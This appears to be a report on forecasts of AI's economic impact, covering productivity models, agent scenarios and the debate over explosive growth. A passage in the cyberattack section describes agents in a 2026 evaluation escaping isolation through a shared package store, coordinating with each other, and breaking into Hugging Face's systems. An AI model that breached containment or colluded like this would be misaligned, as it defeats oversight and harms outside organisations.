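Slow adoption by firms is part of the answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Adoption figures count both someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email and a company that has handed its customer service to agents as users.

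Computers went through a similar delay. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth took about another decade to pick up. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to take five to eight years. Messer founded an AI company and bases this on the belief that each new technology spreads faster than the last.

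Messer also cites the "productivity J-curve", a theory by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that measured productivity falls while firms reorganize around a new technology, then rises once the new methods increase output. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Only the other 95 serve customers, so measured output per employee falls by about 5%, because the statistics don't count the better way of working as output. If many firms are at this early stage, weak productivity figures are as compatible with a large later gain as with none, so the theory can't show that a gain is coming.

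The other main explanation, besides slow adoption, is that agents still lack some abilities. Dwarkesh Patel stresses that models don't learn on the job, but poor judgment and unreliability would have similar effects. Epoch AI, a small organisation that knows the models well, tried to automate its own work, and none of the models met its standard. Reluctant managers or ignorance about AI can't easily explain that result. Adoption has been fast in software, where agents are strongest, which suggests that firms in other fields are waiting partly because agents aren't yet good enough at the work those firms do.

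Measurement problems probably explain less. GDP counts what people pay, so it misses most of the benefit of a free or cheap chatbot. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI's "consumer surplus", the difference between what it is worth to users and what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year in the United States by early 2026, or a little over half a percent of GDP. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is useful but too small to amount to a hidden boom.

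Ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth can also hide AI's effect. If AI saved 25% of the time on 4% of all paid work (invented figures), it would save 1% of working time across the economy. US productivity growth can change by that much from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so economists would need several years of data to be confident that AI was responsible.

The data also describe older agents. When Carollo and colleagues finished most of their work, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had only just passed about 5%, and firms had planned their budgets and staffing around even older models. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, so the statistics for 2027 will be the first that could show how agents of its quality affect the economy. If missing abilities were the main obstacle to adoption, firms' use of AI should rise quickly that year.

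## How much growth do economic models predict?

Published estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to economic growth of 15% a year in 2030. Much of the difference comes from using different values for the share of the economy's work that AI will do. Training compute hardly appears in most of the models, and none has a separate input for how reliable AI agents are or how long a task they can finish.

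### One formula with two very different answers

Many of the estimates use Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The earlier invented example, in which a 30% saving on 0.2% of all costs raised total factor productivity by 0.06%, was an application of it. In general,

productivity gain ≈ share of all costs affected × percentage saving on those costs.

The theorem holds no matter how complicated the trade between firms is, as long as markets work efficiently and the changes are small. It gives a one-time gain, which forecasters divide by the number of years they expect AI to take to spread.

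Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper first released in 2024, breaks the formula into four inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their numbers side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
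| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving from AI | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

The last input is there because AI saves labour costs in this calculation, and tasks also need buildings and equipment.

The tenfold gap comes mostly from the share of the economy that AI changes, and has little to do with how much AI helps on a given task. That share, the product of the first two inputs, is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. Putting Aghion and Bunel's 40% saving into Acemoglu's calculation, with nothing else changed, would raise the gain only to about 1%. Using their 30% share instead would raise it to 4.3%.

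A chatbot that saves more time on the same tasks raises the third input, which cannot exceed 100%. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks at no cost, productivity would rise by only 2.5%. Agents that can do work chatbots can't raise the first two inputs, which have much more room to grow.

In *Miracle or Myth?*, a study for the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) added a model of how industries buy from one another and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That range lies between Acemoglu's total, which comes to 0.07 points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's, which comes to 0.68. Aghion and Bunel also estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by assuming that AI will resemble earlier technological revolutions. This method avoids guesses about particular tasks but depends on the comparison being right.

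### Would better models raise productivity by 20%?

Merali's experiment with office professionals led to a much higher figure from the same formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reaches it in three steps:

1. People with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, so Merali counts them as 1.81 times as productive.
2. Each year of model progress cuts the time per task by 8%. After five years, the middle of the decade, a task takes 0.92^5 = 66% as long, which makes workers 1.81 ÷ 0.66 = 2.75 times as productive as people without AI, a rise of 175%.
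3. With 19.9% of tasks exposed to AI and a labour share of 57%, the gain is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%.

The 175% is the wrong input because it is a rise in output per hour, while Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. If a worker who earns $100 an hour goes from one report an hour to 2.75, the labour cost of a report falls from $100 to about $36, a saving of 63.6%. With the correct number, the formula gives 0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 = 7.2%.

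Merali describes the input as labour cost savings "or productivity boost", but the two are nearly equal only for small changes. A 27% rise in output per hour is equivalent to a 21% saving in labour costs, while a 175% rise is equivalent to a 64% saving.

The corrected figure may be somewhat low, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes and people buy more of things that get cheaper. If firms kept spending the same share of their budgets on these tasks as the cost fell, productivity would rise by about 12%. The original 20% would be right only if halving a task's price relative to other tasks made firms want four times as much of it relative to those tasks.

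Merali also leaves out Acemoglu's second input, the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. Using Acemoglu's figure of 23% would reduce the 7.2% to 1.7%, and using Aghion and Bunel's 50% would reduce it to 3.6%. Low computing costs remove only one obstacle to profitable use, since firms also have to connect AI to their systems and check its work. In mid-2026, most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

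Other choices have modest effects on the result. Using plain averages lowers the initial gain from 81% to 50%, but lowers the result only from 7.2% to 6.4%. Using the tenth year instead of the fifth raises the result to 8.6%. Even if AI were free, the result would be only 11.3%, because the calculation applies to a fifth of all tasks.

That ceiling also limits what compute can add. The corrected formula gives 5.1% with no further progress in models, and 6.4% after five years of growth in training compute at the rate in Merali's sample, which multiplies compute about 8,400 times. In this calculation, giving people any AI at all matters far more than making the models bigger. The extra 1.3 points rest on an estimate of compute's effect that could easily be due to chance.

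Merali suggests that 20% may still be too low because it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. Merali's research received funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation.

### Tools compared with autonomous agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Sytsma, 2025), compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can do a person's whole job, and firms can run as many copies of it as their computers can handle. The comparison therefore estimates the economic value of autonomy, which longer time horizons are supposed to bring.

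In both worlds,

output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is labour. Technology improves only through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

In Tool World, L is the number of human workers, and AI makes each researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World,

L = people + ω × χ × compute.

Here χ is the number of agents one unit of computing equipment can run, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Firms spend 0.3% to 10% of GDP on computing equipment each year. Agents also work as researchers, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. Starting between 2026 and 2030, falling computer prices can make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of equipment.

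Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, with random values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as rich as Tool World after 20 years. In 2% of the runs, it ends up slightly poorer because it has few agents and they are not very productive.

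The gap between the two worlds probably overstates how much autonomy adds to growth, because AI tools in Tool World directly help only researchers. An accountant who uses a chatbot works no faster until the researchers' new ideas reach the rest of the economy. Adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 percentage points a year for direct savings on ordinary tasks would raise Tool World's growth from 2.0% to about 2.7%.

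Agent World, on the other hand, makes the very favourable assumptions that every agent is at least as productive as an average worker, can substitute perfectly for one, and works reliably and safely. Sytsma acknowledges that today's systems may fall short of this, and finds it unsurprising that Agent World grows faster, since the model limits Tool World to the growth of the human population. The results show how much drop-in remote workers would be worth if they existed, but not how close an agent with a 40-hour time horizon, which still fails at half of its longest tasks, comes to being one.

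To find out which inputs matter most, Sytsma shuffled the values of each input in turn and measured how much worse a statistical model then predicted the growth gap. The number of agents per unit of compute mattered most, followed by the share of GDP invested in compute. How good agents are at research also mattered a lot.

In the equation for labour, doubling ω, χ or the stock of compute has the same effect. χ ranks first partly because nobody knows its value, and Sytsma lets it vary by a factor of 1,000, compared with 33 for investment and 10 for ω. This range is also hard to connect to the evidence behind it. Sytsma estimates that matching a human brain for a working day takes about a quarter of a petaflop-day, a standard unit of computation, but assumes that hosting an agent takes between 100 and 100,000 petaflop-days and doesn't explain the difference.

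In Sytsma's model, the price of computing equipment falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year, which implies that the price of a given level of performance falls by about a third annually. Sytsma's assumptions about compute may therefore be too pessimistic, which would partly offset the very optimistic assumptions about what agents can do.

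The fastest growth comes from research. In runs where agents make up more than 90% of researchers, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045, but the advantage is small where they make up less than a quarter. Sytsma interprets this as a threshold. However, the runs with the most AI researchers also have the cheapest and most numerous agents, so it is hard to tell how much the share of AI researchers matters by itself.

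RAND paid for the study from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines the task-based formula with a model of jobs and investment. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the company's economics team built the model. Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Anthropic benefits if investors and customers expect AI to transform the economy. But very little happens in one of the paper's three scenarios, and the paper gives no probabilities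 for any of them.

The model divides US workers into two groups. About 62% have "cognitive" jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, and AI affects only these jobs. AI can either work with a person on a task or replace them. When it replaces them, the wages for the task go to the owners of computers and other capital. Displaced workers look for jobs in the other group, such as construction or care work, which takes time.

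| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
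| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

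In the modest scenario, AI changes 4% of tasks and cuts their cost by 26%, close to Acemoglu's estimates of 4.6% and 27%. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work, the share Aghion and Bunel assumed, but it reaches that share by 2030 instead of over a decade, and it cuts costs by 55% instead of 40%. The definitions differ slightly, but the range again comes largely from how much of the economy's work AI does.

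In the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income, 0.12 is the share of work done with AI, and 0.45 is the cost reduction on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to 36%. GDP rises by much more, 8.3%, because automated work needs equipment and firms invest in it. The country's capital stock grows by 13.8%, which adds about five percentage points to the GDP gain. More than half of the extra output therefore comes from more capital, including data centres, rather than from using existing resources better.

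In the extreme scenario, growth is 15.4% in 2029 because the economy is in transition: AI is becoming able to do more tasks, while firms use it for more of them and it gets better at each. The first two changes can't continue indefinitely, because AI can affect only cognitive work, which makes up 62% of all work.

Workers as a whole receive almost none of the extra income in that scenario. They receive 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI. That is about 60% of the no-AI economy's income (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is what they would have received without AI. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other jobs are 34% higher.

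The unemployment figure depends heavily on how fast wages adjust. If wages for cognitive work fell immediately to the level at which firms would hire everyone looking for such work, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but wages for cognitive work would be 42% lower than without AI.

In the model, faster research adds almost nothing to growth by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research spending rises only as much as GDP does, and better ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because research in their model doesn't improve AI itself. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* reports that, according to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves its own successors.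 The paper includes any such improvement in its assumptions about how capable AI will be, so it can't show whether that improvement is likely.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of the work on those tasks. Hulten's formula then gives a productivity gain so far of about 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The model is therefore consistent with the weak national data, but those data can't be used to choose between the scenarios, which barely diverge until after 2027.

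The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 American adults on what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely they expected people to use it. Using their answers in the model gave a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

### Which assumption moves the answer most?

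The table uses the paper's equations to show the effect of replacing one input in the substantial scenario with its modest or extreme value. The supply of capital is the same in all three scenarios, so for that input the table uses the lowest and highest values the authors tested. These calculations leave out unemployment and faster research, so the starting point is a GDP gain of 8.9% instead of 8.3%.

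| Input changed | GDP gain with the low value | GDP gain with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects (20% or 50%) | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| How often people or firms use AI for them (20% or 60%) | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Productivity gain on that work (35% or 123%) | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| Share done without a worker (50% or 90%) | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Supply of capital (slow to respond or unlimited) | 6.8% | 10.8% |

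The first two inputs, which together set the share of work that AI does, matter most and explain most of the gap between Acemoglu's growth prediction and Aghion and Bunel's. As Korinek told NPR, an AI that "can do amazing things but nobody uses" would have no economic effect.

The models represent compute, autonomy and reliability in very different ways:

| Model | Compute | Autonomy | Reliability |
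|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel | no input | no input | only through cost savings and which tasks are profitable |
| Merali | part of the yearly time saving | no input | only through the measured gain |
| Sytsma | investment in computing equipment and the number of agents it can run | agents count as extra workers | assumed |
| Korinek and colleagues | part of the general supply of capital | share of AI's work done without a person | only through how often people use AI and how much it helps |

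Compute matters most in Sytsma's model, where it determines the size of the workforce. Korinek and colleagues don't separate compute from other capital, so the closest their model comes to a chip shortage is investment that responds slowly. If the supply of capital responds a third as strongly as they assume, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%. Average wages fall by more, from 10% above their level without AI to 9% below it, because the owners of scarce equipment can charge more for it.

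Autonomy has no direct effect on productivity in Hulten's formula, because a given cost saving counts the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. Autonomy affects GDP through investment, since replacing workers requires more equipment. If AI did none of its work alone in the substantial scenario, and everything else stayed the same, the GDP gain would be 4.6% instead of 8.9%. In practice, autonomy probably also increases the share of tasks that AI can do, so counting only its effect on investment understates the value of longer tasks. Merali's participants gained little from chatbots when a task required other software, but an agent that can operate the software could do such tasks.

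Reliability changes the two parts of the formula that affect the result most, although no model includes it explicitly. In the earlier invented example of a $400 task, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves the firm 27%, which happens to be Acemoglu's figure. With a 99% success rate, the saving is more than 80%. With a 50% success rate, the agent costs more than a person, so the firm doesn't use it and the task isn't counted.

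Suppose 60% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI, as Aghion and Bunel assume, but agents are reliable enough to be worth using on only a quarter of them, with a saving of 27%. The productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 2.3%. If better reliability doubles the usable share to half and raises the saving to 82%, the gain becomes 14%. The agents can do the same kinds of task in both cases, so the sixfold difference comes entirely from their reliability.

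## Why might very capable AI still not produce rapid growth?

AI could outperform people at most office work and still raise economic growth only to 4% or 5% a year, because the work it can't do would limit total output. Double-digit growth would require machines to take over most kinds of work, physical as well as mental, within a decade or so. Standard growth theory allows this, so the dispute is mainly about how quickly machines could take over that work.

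### The case for explosive growth

Normally, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to use them. A second laptop, for example, does little for an accountant. If machines can also do the accountant's job, that limit disappears, and a firm can keep reinvesting its profits in more machines to earn more profits.

In an economy where machines do all the work, output grows as fast as the stock of machines:

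growth = s × (Y ÷ K) − d

Here s is the share of output invested, Y ÷ K is yearly output per dollar of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. With invented but ordinary figures, growth is 0.2 × 0.35 − 0.05 = 2%. If AI and robots became so cheap that each dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 0.2 × 1 − 0.05 = 15%. Better technology would then raise output per dollar further, and growth would accelerate.

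AI may also do the research that improves the technology. Discoveries usually get harder to make as the easy ones run out, but a growing number of AI researchers could compensate for that. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which growth becomes explosive. In its model, automation also increases how much each field benefits from research in other fields.

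Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* argues that AI workers could restore a feedback loop that gradually accelerated growth for most of the past 10,000 years. Higher output supported more people, who produced still more output. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when rising output no longer led to a larger workforce. With AI workers, an economy could again turn extra output into extra labour.

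*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of the resulting forecasts. Dario Amodei has said AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, and Aschenbrenner's figure is 30% or more. Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean three doublings in a decade, which is 23% a year.

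Fast growth has precedents. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth sped up after the industrial revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. The richest economies have to invent new methods rather than copy existing ones, as those countries could, but catch-up growth still shows that a society can build factories, homes and power stations at that pace.

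### What double-digit growth would mean

Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, who directs economic research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet money against 15% growth in the United States. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

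They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 2^(1/15) − 1 = 4.7% a year. The table extends the calculation to other rates.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
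| 30% | 51 | 2,620 |

A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it has to average 6.1% over the next ten for income to double in 15 years.

This arithmetic is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it doesn't show that high growth is impossible. People judge what is plausible from life in an economy that grows by about 2% a year, and the proponents' claim is that AI will end that pattern. Moll and Imas's main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things to hold together:

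1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

### How slow tasks limit output

The first condition is hard to meet because many tasks can't replace one another. In a house, for example, extra bricks don't make up for missing wiring. Economists call such tasks "weak links".

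Suppose that half of an economy's tasks produce a quantity x, the other half produce y, and both start at 1. If the two are hard to substitute for each other, total output might be

output = 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y).

If AI makes the first half of the tasks ten times as productive, total output rises from 1 to 1.82. A hundredfold gain raises it to 1.98, and an infinite gain to 2. If everyone who used to do the first half then moves to the second, the second half's output doubles and total output reaches 4, after which better AI for the first half adds nothing.

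The limit still allows fast growth for a while. With the same formula, unlimited output on 30% of tasks would roughly double total output once workers had moved to the remaining tasks. Growth would average about 15% a year if this took five years, but only 3% if it took 25. This helps explain why Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports growth above 20% in a model where AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* likewise says that rapid automation could cause a short surge even if some tasks still need people.

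Charles Jones, a co-author of Anthropic's economic scenarios, and Christopher Tonetti estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, total factor productivity in the US private business sector would have grown 87% less by 2023, even with the same improvements in existing machines.

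In one projection, AI continues the historical pattern and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks industries had automated, a step they describe as "heroic". AI may also spread differently from earlier machines. In their model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so the switch itself brings no gain, and productivity rises only as the machine improves afterwards. An AI agent may instead go from being unable to do a task to doing it for a few percent of a worker's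 wage, in which case much of the gain would come at once.

### Will people buy what machines make?

Growth statistics weight each product by how much people spend on it. Suppose automated products account for half of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. The economy then grows by 15.5%. If automated products become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 10%, growth drops to 3.9%, even though their output still grows by 30% a year.

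Moll and Imas suggest that people could keep spending on things that aren't fully automated, such as messy jobs, services in which customers value the human relationship, and products that need scarce physical inputs. Land is one such input, since better AI can't produce more of it in the centre of a popular city.

People who expect faster growth reply that lower prices create new demand. If a price halves and customers buy three times as much, spending on the product rises by half. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter. Software may fit the first case, since programmers produce far more code when agents lower its cost. Demand for tax returns seems less likely to grow tenfold.

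Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also complain that many objections lack numbers, and that people who expect consumers to refuse AI-made products aren't taking seriously AI that can really substitute for human workers. The first complaint is fair for much of the debate, though Jones and Tonetti have since supplied numbers for the weak-links argument. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) points out a gap in the case for rapid growth, which is that studies of AI and growth rarely cover what people would want the extra output for. A forecast of tenfold income should include some account of what people would buy with it.

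### Who would buy and invest?

Workers may get little of the extra income, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The owners of capital would then have to spend or invest enough to absorb the new output. If they invest it, income from machines will continue to fund more machines.

Growth therefore depends heavily on how much people save. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, in which the gap between those two rates depends on how saving responds to automation. In the formula for an economy run by machines, if each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output, investing 20% of output gives growth of 15%, while investing 7% gives 2%.

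So far, investment has held up better than Moll and Imas's other conditions, since companies are building data centres as fast as they can get chips and power. But rapid growth would also require investment in robots, factories and laboratories, and investment could fall quickly if customers didn't appear.

### Could cyberattacks cancel out the gains?

AI agents can already do damage without being told to. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software packages and used it to post messages to each other. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

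Losses from attacks would have to be very large and keep rising to hold down growth directly. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, and a steady loss of that size would lower growth by one percentage point in the first year only. After that, output would grow at its old rate from a slightly lower level. The indirect effect may be larger. A bank that fears an attack may refuse to give AI agents access to its systems, which would slow automation.

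### Automating research

New technologies differ in how long they raise growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that permanently raised output per hour but made it grow faster only while the invention's use was spreading. The microscope, by contrast, helped scientists make further discoveries. If AI resembles the microscope, its effect on growth could last much longer.

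Research has weak links too. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of how much output could rise if AI did all research work that needs no physical activity. The increase could be as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where experiments take time and equipment.

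As a rough calculation, suppose research now adds one percentage point to annual growth, and that this contribution rises in proportion to research output. A fourfold increase in research output would add three points, taking growth from 2% to 5%, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline. A 15-fold increase across all fields would take it to 16%. Explosive growth therefore depends on whether AI can speed up experiments in the physical world. If discoveries kept getting harder, even these gains would fade unless the number of AI researchers also kept growing.

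EconoTimes also describes a chart by Seb Krier that suggests steeply diminishing returns to AI spending. An index tracked by METR rose by 6.58 points per $1 billion spent in 2024, but by only 0.76 points per $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The chart is weak evidence that research is slowing, because much AI spending goes to serving customers and a point on the index may be worth more at higher levels.

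### Competence and coordination

Firms rely on teams, so high scores for a single AI agent may not transform the economy. Imas and two Google DeepMind colleagues, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, distinguish between competence (skill at particular tasks) and coordination (the ability to work well with others). In their model, competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals outweigh the benefits of dividing the work.

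Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A product needs both skills, so the model combines them with the same kind of formula as the weak-links example. A coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, while a balanced team averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 3 on both tasks has a competence of 3, which is higher than that of any of these people working alone but lower than the team's.

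In the example, the size at which a firm gets the most from each worker is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1.

| Average coordination | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| above 1 | no limit |

Imas and colleagues call AI "supercooperative" when its coordination score is above 1. Each additional AI agent then makes the others more productive, so a single giant firm can undercut everyone else in a large market. They call AI "supercompetent" when it beats every person at every task but stays below this threshold. Supercompetent AI makes production cheaper but doesn't change the best size for an AI firm. Imas and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that crosses both thresholds and also coordinates better than any person.

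Current agents seem to be well below the coordination threshold. The paper cites research in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. It also cites Toby Ord's estimate that a team's output scales with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, which would mean that ten agents produce only three to five times as much as one. But the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often why people use several agents. The break-in at Hugging Face also suggests that agents can sometimes coordinate in large numbers, though not on the work their developers assigned.

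### Why wages might fall before employment

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. In the example, when AI matches the average person working alone, firms can run as many copies as they like for the price of the computing power, and the extra output lowers prices. All 14 people keep their jobs because their teams still outperform AI, but wages fall by 30% for coders and writers and by 46% for coordinators.

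This result depends on how low wages can go. In the example, people keep working until their pay falls to 0.25, the value of their best alternative. If that value is raised to 1, the cost of running one AI copy, jobs can disappear suddenly. When AI coordination reaches about 0.85, firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than human firms, and employment among coders and writers drops from twelve to zero. This happens well before coordination reaches 1, so mass job losses could come before giant AI firms do.

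Early evidence doesn't clearly support the prediction about wages. Studies cited in the paper find that junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, while starting wages have fallen by 4.2%. For these workers, hiring seems to have reacted more than pay. Wages often adjust slowly, and a firm that needs fewer juniors may find it easier to stop hiring than to lower starting pay. The finding that senior workers' jobs and pay have held up fits the model better, since experienced staff do more coordinating.

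### Longer tasks and memory compared with more compute

If weak links matter, extending AI to new tasks is worth more than making it faster at the ones it already does. Suppose AI does half of all tasks ten times as fast as people, and workers don't switch tasks. Output is then 1.82 times its original level. Making the AI ten times faster again raises this to 1.98, but extending the original AI from 50% to 60% of tasks raises it to 2.17.

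Longer time horizons and lasting memory can remove weak links by letting an agent do whole jobs, such as the month-end close. They help little if the obstacle is a physical task or a customer who wants to deal with a human.

Memory may also improve coordination. When people hand over work, they summarize what they know and leave some of it out. Copies of the same model could in principle pass on everything, including documents, partial results and the reasons for earlier decisions. Better shared memory might therefore let more agents work together usefully. According to research cited by Imas and colleagues, adding agents currently brings only about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

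Developers still need raw compute to build and run such agents. But the model suggests that if more compute only makes agents better at isolated tasks, prices and wages may change a great deal while firms keep roughly the same structure.

### Robots and new firms

Robots are the most direct answer to the problem of physical work. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, assumes that transformative AI arrives and expects growth in the richest countries to come from robots. Once capable robots exist, building enough of them might not take very long. As a made-up example, if factories built one million robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have built 63 million after six years, roughly one for every US worker outside the cognitive jobs in Anthropic's model. It is harder to predict when robots will be able to do most of those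 workers' jobs, and whether factories can get enough chips, motors and metals.

New firms could avoid another obstacle, the slow reorganisation of old ones, because a company that starts with agents has no existing departments to redesign. Studies cited by Imas and colleagues find that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups, with a lower share of managers and entry-level staff. The difference is modest, and these firms are still a small part of the economy.

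However, their model shows that change could speed up if AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, because the new firms can take over a market without waiting for established companies to adapt. This weakens Imas and Moll's case for slow automation, at least in markets where a new firm can win customers quickly. An AI-only firm might take a software company's customers within months, but a new hospital or electricity supplier would first need buildings, equipment and permits.

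## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and many underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Forecasts for the whole economy look accurate so far, but they have hardly been tested, because most forecasters expected little effect on national output by 2026, including many who expect very fast growth later.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

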